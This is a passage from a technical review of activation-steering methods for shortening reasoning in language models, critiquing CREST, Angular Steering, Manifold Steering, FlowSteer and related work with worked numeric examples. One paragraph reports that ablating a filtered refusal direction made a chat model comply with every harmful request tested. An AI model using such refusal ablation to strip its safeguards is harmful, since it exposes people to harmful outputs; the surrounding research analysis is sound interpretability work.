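For example, if $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$, ablation gives $(0, 4)$, and stretching that by 5/4 gives $x' = (0, 5)$. Since $x$ and $x'$ have the same length, the edit is equivalent to rotating $x$ within the plane that contains $x$ and $\hat{v}$. The rotation angle is $90° - \theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $\hat{v}$. Here $\theta$ is about 53°, so the edit rotates $x$ by about 37°.

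The right angle depends on the vector having length 1, because otherwise $\hat{v}^{\top}\hat{v}$ is not 1 and the two terms don't cancel. With $v = (2, 0)$, the same formula would send (3, 4) to about (−4.6, 2.0), far past the right angle. With $v = (0.5, 0)$, it would send (3, 4) to about (2.5, 4.4), only a small change. Zhang and colleagues define $v$ as an average activation and don't mention rescaling it. The instructions for the code, *CREST*, describe the stored vector only as a "Steering direction". Since the stated purpose of the edit is to make the activation orthogonal to the vector, the code presumably rescales the vector somewhere.

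CREST makes this edit only at the last token of each step, the blank line, but the edit can still affect the whole next step. The activations at the blank line help determine the next word, which is where a "Wait" would often appear, and later tokens can attend back to the edited position.

### Some activations turn much further than others

The activation $x = (4.9, 1)$ also has a length of about 5. Ablation leaves (0, 1), and stretching that to the original length gives about (0, 5). The edit turns the activation by about 78 degrees and makes the second number five times larger, although that number had nothing to do with the steering vector.

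In general, everything at a right angle to the vector grows by a factor of $1/\sin\theta$:

| Angle between output and vector | Turn | Growth of everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 0° | none |
| 60° | 30° | 1.15 times |
| 45° | 45° | 1.4 times |
| 30° | 60° | 2 times |
| 11.5° | 78.5° | 5 times |
| 5° | 85° | 11.5 times |

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to a right angle, so a vector that represented one narrow behaviour would tend to account for a small part of the head's output. If it accounted for a tenth of the squared length, the rest of the output would grow by about 5%, but if it accounted for nine tenths, the rest would more than triple.

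The edit also changes activations that point away from the vector. For example, (−3, 4) becomes (0, 5). If a positive first number promotes checking, this head's output discouraged it, and the edit removes that influence. An edit meant to suppress non-linear steps could therefore encourage some of them.

All three activations, (3, 4), (4.9, 1) and (−3, 4), end at practically the same point. In mathematics, a rotation usually means one fixed turn applied to every vector, which an opposite turn can undo. CREST's edit turns each activation by a different amount, and the original can't be recovered from the result. The two-dimensional example exaggerates the loss, since the edit removes only one of many dimensions in a real model, but the amount of stretching still varies from one activation to the next.

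### What else is in the average?

CREST's vector is an average, not a difference in means, so it includes whatever the head outputs at the end of every step, such as a signal that a paragraph has finished. It may also include any constant offset in the head's output and, since all the calibration problems are mathematical, features of mathematical text.

In the earlier example, where backtracking steps averaged (5, 4) and other steps (2, 4), the difference in means points along (1, 0). With that direction, CREST's formula would turn a typical non-backtracking activation, (2, 4), by 27 degrees to (0, 4.5). With the average (5, 4), scaled to length 1, it turns the same activation by 65 degrees to (−2.8, 3.5). This second rotation puts the first number, the one related to backtracking, far below its average for either kind of step.

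Activations close to the average fare worse. If an activation equals (5, 4) exactly, ablation leaves nothing and the formula divides by zero. An exact match is very unlikely in practice, but near matches also behave badly:

| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| (5, 4.5) | (−4.2, 5.3) |
| (5, 3.5) | (3.8, −4.8) |

These two activations start out almost the same and end up pointing in nearly opposite directions. The edit removes what they had in common and scales up a small difference, which could easily be noise, to the full length of the activation.

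How often this happens in a real model depends on how tightly a head's outputs cluster around their average. If they vary widely around a small average, the problem is minor. One way to check is to measure the angle between a head's average over non-linear steps and its average over linear ones. A small angle would mean that the steering vector mostly represents what the two kinds of step share. Zhang and colleagues don't report this angle. They had already labelled the steps, so they could have computed it, or used the difference in means, with almost no extra work.

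### A subspace shared by a layer's heads

Zhang and colleagues do recognise that the average is a noisy vector. They describe it as the sum of a true "reasoning" direction and irrelevant components, and they use PCA to filter it. For each step, they add up the activations of all the heads in a layer. They run PCA on these sums, and the top $n$ eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix $Q_n$. Each head's vector becomes

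$$v_{\text{filtered}} = Q_n Q_n^{\top} v .$$

Zhang and colleagues use one subspace for all the heads in a layer because they think separate subspaces would make the heads' vectors hard to compare. They don't give the value of $n$. Their rotation formula contains $v$, the symbol for the unfiltered vector, but they presumably mean the filtered one, since the filter would otherwise have no purpose.

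They plot the variance of each of the 12 heads in the last layer of the 1.5B model as evidence that the useful information lies in a small subspace. The top 100 principal components hold nearly all of the variance. Whether 100 is small depends on what they measured. A head's output has 128 dimensions in this model, so needing 100 would be unremarkable. After the output matrix $W_O$ maps that output into the residual stream, it has 1,536 dimensions, and 100 looks like a very small share.

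The plot's horizontal axis runs to about 1,500, so it must show the stretched contributions. The shared subspace also suggests this, because the heads' outputs are in the same coordinates only after $W_O$. Before $W_O$, the fifth number in one head's output has no particular relation to the fifth number in another's, so adding them would make little sense.

However, the plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Any head's contribution, cognitive or not, is a matrix applied to 128 numbers, so it can vary along at most 128 of the 1,536 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly over those 128, the top 100 components would hold 78% of it. They hold "nearly all" of it, so the variance is somewhat concentrated, but most of the reduction from 1,536 dimensions to 100 follows from the architecture.

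The filter may still correct some of the error in the average. Suppose the second number in the backtracking example is always 4. It has no variance, so PCA's top component is (1, 0), and projecting (5, 4) onto it gives (5, 0), which is the right direction. But if the second number varies widely with the topic of the problem, the top component is close to (0, 1), and the projection is roughly (0, 4), which is useless for steering backtracking.

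If $n$ is large, the filter changes little in either case. One folder in the code's example path for Qwen3-30B has "low_rank_1000" in its name. If the 1,000 is the number of components, the filter keeps about half of the 2,048 dimensions in that model's hidden state. But it could refer to something else, such as the 1,000 steps of each kind that Zhang and colleagues sampled to train their probes.

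This filter makes CREST partly a subspace method, because each head's direction must lie in a subspace shared by the whole layer. Manifold Steering applies a similar projection to a direction in the full hidden state. CREST still removes only one direction per head. The filter can also tilt that direction out of the 128 dimensions the head can write to. Removing it would then add something to the residual stream that the head could never have produced, which makes CREST harder to describe as simply reducing a head's output.

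### Rotating by a chosen angle

CREST's formula always rotates the hidden state to 90 degrees from the steering vector. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) lets the user choose the final angle.

They rotate hidden states in a fixed plane, defined by two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, $b_1$, is the behaviour's direction, computed as a difference in means. To find the second, they compute a difference in means at many points throughout the network, apply PCA to the resulting directions and take the top component. They then remove its overlap with $b_1$ and rescale it to get $b_2$. The plane therefore contains the behaviour's direction and the main way that direction varies through the network.

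Let $p$ be the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies in this plane. To move it to a target angle $\theta$, Vu and Nguyen compute

$$p = (b_1b_1^{\top} + b_2b_2^{\top})\,h, \qquad h' = (h - p) + \lVert p\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2).$$

At 0 degrees, the part of the hidden state in the plane points along the behaviour's direction. At 90 degrees it has no component along that direction, and at 180 degrees it points the opposite way. The rotation doesn't change the part outside the plane or the hidden state's total length.

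A three-dimensional example shows how Angular Steering differs from CREST. Let $h = (3, 4, 12)$, which has length 13, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the first two axes. Angular Steering with a target of 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). CREST's formula with $\hat{v} = (1, 0, 0)$ gives about (0, 4.1, 12.3). Both results have length 13 and no first component. CREST restores the lost length by scaling up all the remaining components equally, whereas Angular Steering adds it all to $b_2$. The choice of $b_2$ therefore matters, because a turn to 90 degrees strengthens whatever $b_2$ represents. With a target of 0 degrees, Angular Steering gives (5, 0, 12), which amplifies the behaviour. CREST's formula can only remove the component along $\hat{v}$.

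Vu and Nguyen also describe an adaptive version that rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along $b_1$. It would leave (−3, 4) unchanged, which avoids encouraging a behaviour while trying to suppress it. CREST's published formula has no such condition, but the default mode in the code includes a threshold. According to the instructions, an "awareness" score, apparently based on the probe's weights, sets the strength of the edit.

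### Adding and ablating, seen as turns

Vu and Nguyen show that both adding a vector and ablating a direction amount to rotations if one restores the activation's length afterwards. Suppose an activation has component $c$ along the direction $\hat{u}$, and the rest of it has length $s$. Its angle $\theta_0$ with $\hat{u}$ satisfies $\tan\theta_0 = s/c$. Adding $\alpha\hat{u}$ changes the component to $c + \alpha$ and leaves $s$ alone, so the new angle satisfies

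$$\tan\theta = \frac{s}{c+\alpha}.$$

For (3, 4), the angle starts at 53 degrees. Adding $2\hat{u}$ reduces it to 39 degrees. Subtracting $3\hat{u}$, which is the same as ablation here, increases it to 90 degrees, and subtracting $8\hat{u}$ increases it to 141 degrees. Adding or subtracting a finite multiple of $\hat{u}$ can't bring the angle to exactly 0 or 180 degrees, because neither operation changes $s$.

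These turns take place in the plane through the activation and $\hat{u}$, which is different for every activation. So addition and ablation are special cases of rotation in general, but not of rotation in Vu and Nguyen's fixed plane. Vu and Nguyen avoid the changing plane partly because it may contain other prominent features of the activation, which the edit would then disturb. Their objection applies to CREST, which uses the changing plane. In the (4.9, 1) example, the feature that grew fivefold was whatever else the head was writing.

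The table applies each edit to the three activations from before, with $\hat{u} = (1, 0)$.

| Edit | (3, 4) | (4.9, 1) | (−3, 4) | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract $2\hat{u}$ | (1, 4) | (2.9, 1) | (−5, 4) | Can rise or fall |
| Ablate $\hat{u}$ | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | Never rises |
| CREST's formula | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | Unchanged |
| Rotate to 60° | (2.5, 4.3) | (2.5, 4.3) | (2.5, 4.3) | Unchanged |

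Zhang and colleagues chose rotation mainly to avoid tuning the strength of the edit for each model, and they attribute this advantage to preserving the activation's length. But ablation doesn't preserve length, and it has no strength to tune either. Neither edit needs tuning because both always leave the activation at a right angle to the steering direction. Their other reason is that activations in language models sometimes have extreme sizes, which can make steering unstable. This is a fair objection to subtracting a large vector, which can make an activation longer, but not to ablation, which can only make it shorter.

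The script published with the code also uses a steering coefficient of −4 in a length-preserving mode, which may conflict with the claim that CREST needs no strength setting. The instructions don't give the formula for this mode. If it subtracts $4\hat{v}$ and then restores the length, (3, 4) becomes about (−1.2, 4.9), a turn of 51 degrees instead of 37. Users would then have to choose the strength as well as the number of heads.

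### Does the length of a head's output matter?

Vu and Nguyen's main argument for preserving length comes from the normalisation layers in modern language models. Before each attention block and each MLP, these models apply RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation) to the hidden state:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}} \odot g ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\odot g$ means multiplying each coordinate by its own learned weight. Making $h$ ten times longer has no effect on the result, so the next block receives information only about its direction. Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering should change the direction and leave the length alone. In their experiments they rotate the activations just after normalisation, when the model has already standardised the length.

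The argument is slightly weaker for edits made before normalisation because the residual stream also carries the unnormalised hidden state forward. Later layers add their outputs to this state, which changes its direction less when it is long than when it is short.

For a single head the argument fails, because the model adds the head's contribution to the residual stream before it normalises the sum. The length of the contribution determines how far it turns that sum. Suppose everything else in the residual stream adds up to (20, 10) and one head contributes (4.9, 1):

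| Treatment of the head | Its contribution | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | (4.9, 1) | (24.9, 11) |
| Ablation | (0, 1) | (20, 11) |
| CREST's formula | (0, 5) | (20, 15) |

Without an edit, this head raises the second number by a tenth, from 10 to 11. Ablation keeps that increase but removes the head's effect on the first number. After CREST's edit, the head raises the second number by half. Normalisation rescales each of these totals but cannot remove the difference in their directions. Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream. This standardises the size of the heads' combined output, but a head that writes a longer vector still contributes a larger share.

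Restoring the length may help when CREST edits a third or more of the heads at once, since ablation alone might noticeably weaken the attention layers' total contribution. Running CREST on the same heads with the same vectors, with and without the rescaling, could test this. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so when their edit shortens a chain of thought, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from removing the steering vector and how much from enlarging the rest of each head's output.

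The code's default mode may steer the attention output of a whole layer rather than individual heads. It makes the change after the output projection, the multiplication by $W_O$, and software for running these models normally adds a layer's heads together in that same step. The instructions store a separate steering vector for each head, so the code may compute the heads' contributions one at a time. If it edits their sum instead, the default mode's results would be poor evidence about the particular heads that CREST selected.

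## How does steering within a subspace work?

Manifold Steering removes one direction from a reasoning model's hidden state, much like ordinary directional ablation. It first discards any part of that direction that lies outside the small subspace where the hidden states vary most. CREST filters its head vectors in a similar way. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* (2025) that the filter helps because overthinking lies in that subspace. The filter probably makes steering more stable, but their data can't show that overthinking lies in the subspace, or even that the direction they filter represents overthinking.

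### Redundant and concise problems

The direction comes from two sets of maths problems. Huang and colleagues draw 20,000 questions from OpenMathInstruct-2, a large training set, and have each model answer every question five times. They keep 500 questions for each set:

| | Redundant set | Concise set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of all five answers | Over 16,000 tokens, still unfinished | Under 1,000 tokens |
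| Hesitation words such as "wait" | More than 20 | None |
| Where they read the hidden state | At a "wait" partway through the answer | At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning |

For each layer they compute the difference in means between the two sets and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction $\hat{r}$. This step uses 100 questions from each set, minus outliers. They then pick the layer whose direction steers best, and edit the hidden state along that one direction at every layer and every token:

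$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is directional ablation, and smaller values remove only part of the component. Because the edit follows every layer, even a small $\alpha$ can remove most of the component by the last layer. If each of the 28 layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adds one unit along $\hat{r}$, the hidden state ends up with a component of 28 without the edit. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the strength that Huang and colleagues chose for this model, the component settles at about 2.3, because each edit then removes as much as the latest layer added.

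### Turning up the strength

The case for a subspace starts with an experiment in which Huang and colleagues steer this 7B model along the unfiltered direction on MATH-500. As $\alpha$ rises, the answers get shorter and then level off. Beyond about 1.5, they lengthen again, almost to their unsteered length. Some of this output is degenerate. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, the model writes a 1 followed by a long run of zeros.

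Their diagnosis is that the difference in means mixes two things:

$$r = r_{\text{overthinking}} + r_{\text{other}} .$$

Removing the first part shortens the reasoning. Removing the second part, called interference, disrupts abilities unrelated to overthinking, and at high strength this damage outweighs the benefit.

To separate the two parts, they run PCA on the hidden states from their data. In the 7B model, the top ten principal components hold over 70% of the variance, although the hidden state has 3,584 dimensions. They conclude that the activations lie close to a low-dimensional manifold, and they assume that the overthinking direction lies there too. With the top $k$ components as the columns of $U$, the filtered direction is

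$$\hat{r}_{\text{filtered}} = \frac{UU^{\top} r}{\lVert UU^{\top} r \rVert} .$$

This direction replaces $\hat{r}$ in the edit, and nothing else changes.

A three-dimensional example shows how the filter could help. Let $\hat{r} = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$, and suppose that hidden states vary a lot in the first two numbers and hardly at all in the third. For the hidden state (5, 2, 1), full ablation along $\hat{r}$ gives about (1.3, 2, −1.8), which moves the third number much further than it ever moves naturally. Later layers have probably never received a third number of −1.8, so edits like this one could quite plausibly cause gibberish. The filter reduces the direction to (1, 0, 0), and ablation then gives (0, 2, 1), which leaves the third number unchanged.

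The "manifold" in Manifold Steering is a flat subspace, and the edit still removes only one direction. If the method works, that is evidence that the behaviour can be steered along a single, cleaner direction, not that it needs ten dimensions.

In the strength experiment, the filtered direction keeps reducing the token count at strengths where the unfiltered one no longer does. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it shortens the 7B model's answers on MATH-500 by 77.1%, but accuracy drops, so Huang and colleagues chose 0.3. At the strengths they chose, the four models they tested used 11% to 71% fewer tokens on maths problems, mostly without losing accuracy.

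### Is interference the right explanation?

The formula itself could explain some of the trouble at high strength. Above $\alpha = 1$, the edit reverses the component instead of just removing it. A component of 4 becomes 0 at strength 1, −2 at strength 1.5 and −4 at strength 2. A component of −3 becomes 3 at strength 2. If a negative component marks a state that already favours concise reasoning, the edit pushes that state towards overthinking. Above 2, each edit increases the component's magnitude, and the growth compounds over 28 layers, so a high enough strength would wreck the model even if the direction were perfectly clean.

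The filtered direction goes through the same formula without the same rebound, so the formula can't fully explain the rebound. But the same $\alpha$ can produce edits of different sizes. The size of the edit is $\alpha$ times the hidden state's component along the direction, and that component tends to vary more for directions inside the subspace. If ten principal components hold 70% of the variance, a random direction among them holds about 7%, while a random direction in the full space holds 1/3,584, or about 0.03%. The typical spread along the former is roughly sixteen times as large. The filtered version already works at $\alpha = 0.1$, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of a purer direction, but the edit may simply be larger. Plotting accuracy and token count against the average size of the edit, rather than against $\alpha$, would separate these explanations.

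Token counts also have the same weakness as CREST's step counts. An answer that repeats zeros until it reaches the length limit raises the average without any checking. A direction that makes the model give a short wrong answer would produce a smoothly falling curve.

### How much noise does the filter remove?

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical estimate of the interference. The difference in means comes from a limited sample, so part of it is sampling noise. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, $P = UU^{\top}$ is the projection onto the subspace, and the two sets contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples, they estimate the expected squared length of the interference as

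$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_{\text{other}} \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((I-P)\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{C}{n_1} + \frac{C}{n_2} .$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, sums the noise variance over all dimensions outside the subspace. Huang and colleagues call the result significant but don't quantify it.

Their own figures allow a rough one. With 100 examples in each set, $\Sigma$ is $C/50$, so the noise in the direction has a squared length of about 2% of the total variance. Because the subspace holds over 70% of the variance, it also holds over 70% of this noise. The filter therefore removes less than a third of it:

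| Choice of data and filter | Noise left in the direction (share of total variance) |
| --- | --- |
| 100 examples per set, no filter | 2% |
| 100 examples per set, filter | over 1.4% |
| 500 examples per set, no filter | 0.4% |

Huang and colleagues used all 500 examples in each set to find the subspace. Using them all to compute the direction as well would have removed far more sampling noise than the filter does. So if the filter helps, it is probably because, as in the three-dimensional example, it stops the edit from moving the hidden state in directions where the state rarely varies. A small error in those directions may do more harm than a larger one elsewhere.

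The formula also takes for granted the point at issue. Write $\delta$ for the true difference between the two sets, the one that unlimited data would reveal. The expected squared length outside the subspace is then

$$\operatorname{tr}\big((I-P)\,\Sigma\big) + \lVert (I-P)\,\delta \rVert^2 .$$

The proof omits the second term, which is valid only if $\delta$ lies entirely inside the subspace. The theorem assumes this condition, so it can't be evidence for it. If part of the difference between redundant and concise reasoning lies outside the subspace, the filter removes signal along with noise.

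A companion theorem states that the disturbance grows from layer to layer. Its proof assumes that each layer amplifies the disturbance by a factor greater than 1, without deriving or measuring that factor.

### What separates the two sets?

The two sets differ in much more than overthinking. The redundant activations all come from the word "wait", often deep into a long answer, while the concise activations all come from the line break that opens the reasoning, before the model has done any. The difference in means could therefore encode the word the model has just read, that word's position in the text, or whether the model has already done any reasoning.

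The questions also differ. A question enters the redundant set only if the model fails to finish it in all five attempts. Some of these are surely easy problems on which the model keeps repeating its reasoning, but others may be too hard for it. Searching longer on a hard problem isn't overthinking in any useful sense, so the direction might also encode difficulty.

Manifold Steering selects its two sets of questions separately, according to Huang and colleagues' appendix. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the method as comparing a verbose and a concise answer to the same prompt, which would be a fairer comparison.

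Huang and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with that procedure. They plot the hidden states from both sets and find that the two sets overlap in the early layers and separate in the middle and late ones, which they take as support for a meaningful overthinking direction. But if one set always ends in "wait" and the other always in a line break, the sets should be easiest to separate in the earliest layers, which are closest to the words themselves. Perhaps the two-dimensional plot hides the separation.

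The choice of layer is another reason to suspect that the direction follows the wording. In all four models, the best direction came from the last layer or the one before it, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. At that stage, the model is about to convert the hidden state into scores for the next token. The likely next tokens after "wait" include a comma, while those at the start of the reasoning include openings such as "Okay". A direction found there may mostly represent this difference in likely next tokens.

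Directions from nearby layers behaved quite differently. These are the results for the 7B model on MATH-500:

| Source of the direction | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 88.2% | 3,824 |
| Layer 10 | 88.2% | 3,701 |
| Layer 20 | 80.6% | 1,906 |
| Layer 25 | 72.2% | 1,070 |
| Layer 27 | 88.4% | 2,239 |

Steering with the layer-25 direction lowers accuracy by sixteen points. If the model represented overthinking along one stable direction from its middle layers onwards, it should respond similarly to the directions from layers 25 and 27. This evidence isn't decisive, because different layers may need different steering strengths. Huang and colleagues also chose the layer and strength using results on MATH-500, one of their test sets.

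This doesn't contradict the finding that steering shortens the reasoning. A direction representing that the model has just written "wait" might have the same effect, because without that signal the model could continue as if it had expressed no doubt. Huang and colleagues also reverse the edit and find that the model becomes more hesitant and checks itself repeatedly, which fits either reading. A better dataset would take both kinds of activation from the same word at similar positions, for example from a "wait" that leads to a useful correction and one that leads to a pointless check.

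### Where activations lie and where a behaviour lies

Hidden states can lie close to a low-dimensional subspace even if a behaviour depends on a direction outside it. The filter keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it could remove a direction that overthinking depends on if hidden states vary very little along it. CREST's filter has the same weakness.

The filter's effect depends on which data went into the PCA, and Huang and colleagues' text and figure caption disagree about this. The text describes PCA on both sets together, while the caption mentions only the redundant set. If they pooled the sets, the gap between the two averages adds to the variance. For sets of equal size, a gap of 10 adds 25 to the variance along the direction of the gap. A wide gap would therefore appear among the top components whatever caused it, and the filter would hardly change the direction.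 If they used only the redundant set, the components describe how redundant states differ from one another, and there is no particular reason for the difference between redundant and concise states to lie among them.

Low-dimensional hidden states also appear outside overthinking. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden states while a range of models responded to general prompts about common sense, language and concepts. They estimated how many independent directions the states spread out in, a different measure from PCA's share of variance, and the number was often below ten. Models with lower numbers did not reason more reliably. Huang and colleagues would presumably have found a compact subspace in almost any collection of hidden states, and theirs was unusually uniform because every activation came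 from one of two tokens.

A few very large entries in the hidden state could also produce the 70% figure. Li and colleagues report that some entries in a reasoning model's hidden state are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and often dominate its length. If ten of the 3,584 entries had a standard deviation of 50 and the others had a standard deviation of 1, those ten would account for 87% of the variance, even if the model used the other 3,574 for everything of interest. Repeating the PCA after rescaling each entry by its typical spread would show whether this had happened.

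### What would a random subspace do?

One control would replace the ten principal components with ten random directions. I expect steering along these to do almost nothing at the same $\alpha$, because a random ten-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional space contains about 0.3% of the squared length of a given vector, and hidden states barely vary inside it. The comparison would then show only that PCA finds directions with a lot of variance.

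Two other controls would be more informative. The first would filter the direction with the ten principal components of hidden states from ordinary text, or from reasoning with no sign of overthinking. If the filtered direction steers just as well, the subspace has no special connection to overthinking. The second would steer along random directions inside the original subspace, with pushes of equal size. If those also shorten the reasoning, the difference in means adds little. Huang and colleagues don't report any of these comparisons, so their results reach grade 2 (editable) but not grade 3 (specific).

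They also applied the same filter to a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. With the filtered direction, the model complied with 100% of the harmful requests tested, compared with 74% for the unfiltered direction at strength 2. This weakly suggests that the filter is a good general way to clean up a steering vector, which would make its success with overthinking less informative about overthinking in particular.

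### Keeping the state inside a region

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) also uses a flat PCA subspace, with 10 to 16 dimensions. The method defines a region of the subspace and moves the hidden state only when it is outside that region, rather than removing a direction.

To find the target region, Hou and colleagues give the model 300 maths questions in two ways. The first way includes the correct answer and instructions to be brief, and the researchers keep only the polished solution that follows the model's reasoning. The second way gives the model only the question. They then run both kinds of text back through the model after the same plain prompt and record the hidden state at each blank line. The states from the brief solutions form a compact cluster, with the ordinary states scattered around it. The researchers divide the scattered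 states into groups and fit a flat boundary between each group and the cluster, which gives eight boundaries that enclose the target region.

While the model writes, the method checks the hidden state $x$ at each blank line. If its projection $z$ lies outside the region, the method finds the nearest point inside, $z^*$, and shifts the hidden state by the difference. With the subspace's directions as the columns of $U$, the edit is

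$$x' = x + U\,(z^* - z) .$$

This method leaves the part of $x$ outside the subspace unchanged. It also doesn't move a state that is already inside the region, so it avoids the reversals that Manifold Steering's formula produces at high strength. On four models with 1.5B to 14B parameters, Hou and colleagues report 11.8% to 52.8% fewer tokens, with accuracy gains of up to 12.1%.

This comparison is cleaner than Huang and colleagues' because both kinds of hidden state come from blank lines within a solution. But a polished write-up by a model that already knows the answer differs in style from thinking aloud, so the region may partly reflect polished writing. Ordinary solutions that stray further from the region tend to be longer (a rank correlation of 0.50) and more often wrong, but hard problems could cause the distance, the length and the errors.

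Hou and colleagues also propose a useful definition of a wasteful step. They sample ten continuations from just before a step and ten from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer and how many more tokens it needs. In their example, a step that begins "But wait, hold on" lengthens the whole solution by about 620 tokens on average, while a plain step that sets out to solve for each case lengthens it by about 941. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, but the example suggests that hesitation words are not the same as wasted effort. The method doesn't use this measure to build its region, because measuring every step would take too much computation.

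### When a straight line misses the shape

All these methods assume that a flat subspace is good enough. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it sometimes isn't. Its method is also called manifold steering, but it has little in common with Huang and colleagues' method.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Averaging the hidden states at layer 28 for each of the seven possible answers gives seven points, and a smooth curve through them forms a closed loop with the days in order. Replacing the hidden state with successive points along the loop from Tuesday to Friday moves the model's preferred answer through Wednesday and Thursday. A straight line between the same two days cuts across the inside of the loop,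 and the model's answer jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Across the four tasks, outputs along the curve stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues then run the test in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for the hidden states that produce it. The search does not use the curve, but the hidden states it finds for weekdays match the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. Huang and colleagues find a shape in the activations and assume that it matters for the behaviour, without an equivalent test.

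Wurgaft and colleagues' method would be difficult to apply to backtracking. It requires values with a known order, and nobody knows how, or whether, the states of a model about to backtrack are ordered. It also measures the probabilities of a single next token, while backtracking unfolds over many tokens. They did not test any reasoning behaviours, and they list abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy as future work.

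*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only two labelled groups. Its method first maps each hidden state into a space that also represents products of the state's entries, such as $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ for a state $(x_1, x_2)$. PCA in that larger space (kernel PCA) can pick up curved patterns in the original one. For example, suppose one group is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other around a circle of radius 2, both centred on the origin. The difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction, but the averages of $x_1^2$ are 0.5 and 2. Moving the states in a straight line in the larger space can then correspond to moving every original point outwards, each in its own direction.

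Curveball Steering adds the difference in means in that larger space and maps the result back. Because this return mapping is approximate, the method also restores the part of the original state that the mapping failed to capture. Raval and colleagues compared it with a straight push in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. On multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as power-seeking, Curveball Steering had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. For power-seeking in the Llama model, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight push. On tone in open-ended writing, the straight push did better in four of eight comparisons and tied in one. Raval and colleagues did not test reasoning models or reasoning behaviours.

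They also present direct evidence of curvature, but it is weaker than it looks. They train networks that compress hidden states into short codes and then decode them, and they measure the distance between two states through the decoder. They divide this by the straight-line distance between the two codes and treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But a decoder that uniformly stretched a flat space to five times its size would also give a ratio of 5 everywhere.

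### Learning the path

Li and colleagues' method, FlowSteer, does target reasoning. It takes its training data from SEAL, an earlier method that steers by shifting hidden states in a straight line. Like CREST, SEAL uses keywords to label reasoning steps, but it sorts the steps into reflection, changes of approach and plain execution. FlowSteer uses the hidden states from plain execution as its target and the rest as its source.

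SEAL adds the same vector to every hidden state. FlowSteer trains a small network $v$ to decide where each state should go. Training pairs a source state $x_0$ with a target state $x_1$, picks a point between them, and asks the network for the way across:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v(x_t, t) \approx x_1 - x_0 .$$

During generation, FlowSteer starts at the model's hidden state and follows $v$ in small steps from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. Because many training pairs cross the same region, the network learns an average velocity there, and the resulting path usually bends. Two states can therefore move in different directions, which is impossible with a single steering vector. The oversized entries in the hidden state make training fragile. Without special scaling and a loss function that limits their influence, the steered models solve almost no problems.

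On three measures of the distance between collections of states, FlowSteer's steered states were on average 5.4 times closer to the target than SEAL's. The difference in the models' output was far smaller. Averaged over five maths and coding benchmarks, FlowSteer used 3% to 9% fewer tokens than SEAL, and its accuracy was 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher. Compared with the unsteered models, SEAL's straight shift alone saved 86% as many tokens as FlowSteer in the 1.5B model, 63% in the 7B model and 71% in the 32B model.

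The learned path may not even account for the remainder. Source and target states lie close together, so the network often learns velocities near zero, and some states hardly move. Li and colleagues add a guidance term to move them further. This term is a linear function of the hidden state, calculated from the averages and spreads of the two groups without any learning. In the 1.5B model, FlowSteer without guidance averaged 52.3% accuracy and 5,615 tokens, compared with 56.5% and 5,341 for SEAL. Nearly all the gap in accuracy comes from six problems on AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, the learned path and the straight shift were about equally accurate. Li and colleagues didn't count how often the steered models verified or backtracked, so a curved path might still change those behaviours in ways that accuracy and length don't capture.

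## Do verification and backtracking have directions of their own?

CREST's keyword labels and Manifold Steering's single overthinking direction both group different kinds of hesitation together. Other researchers have computed a separate vector for each behaviour. Steering along these vectors changes how often the behaviours occur, but the vectors may not represent the behaviours themselves. A vector for the model's confidence changes the probability of backtracking about as well as a vector built for that purpose, and no removal experiment so far has completely eliminated a behaviour. There is even less evidence for verification, because most studies leave it out or merge it with backtracking.

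### A vector for each behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues gave 500 tasks, ranging from formal logic to lateral thinking, to three of DeepSeek's distilled models (1.5B, 8B and 14B parameters). GPT-4o then divided each chain of thought into passages and labelled each with one of six behaviours: restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. Ordinary models restate and deduce about as much as reasoning models do, so the researchers steered only the other four behaviours.

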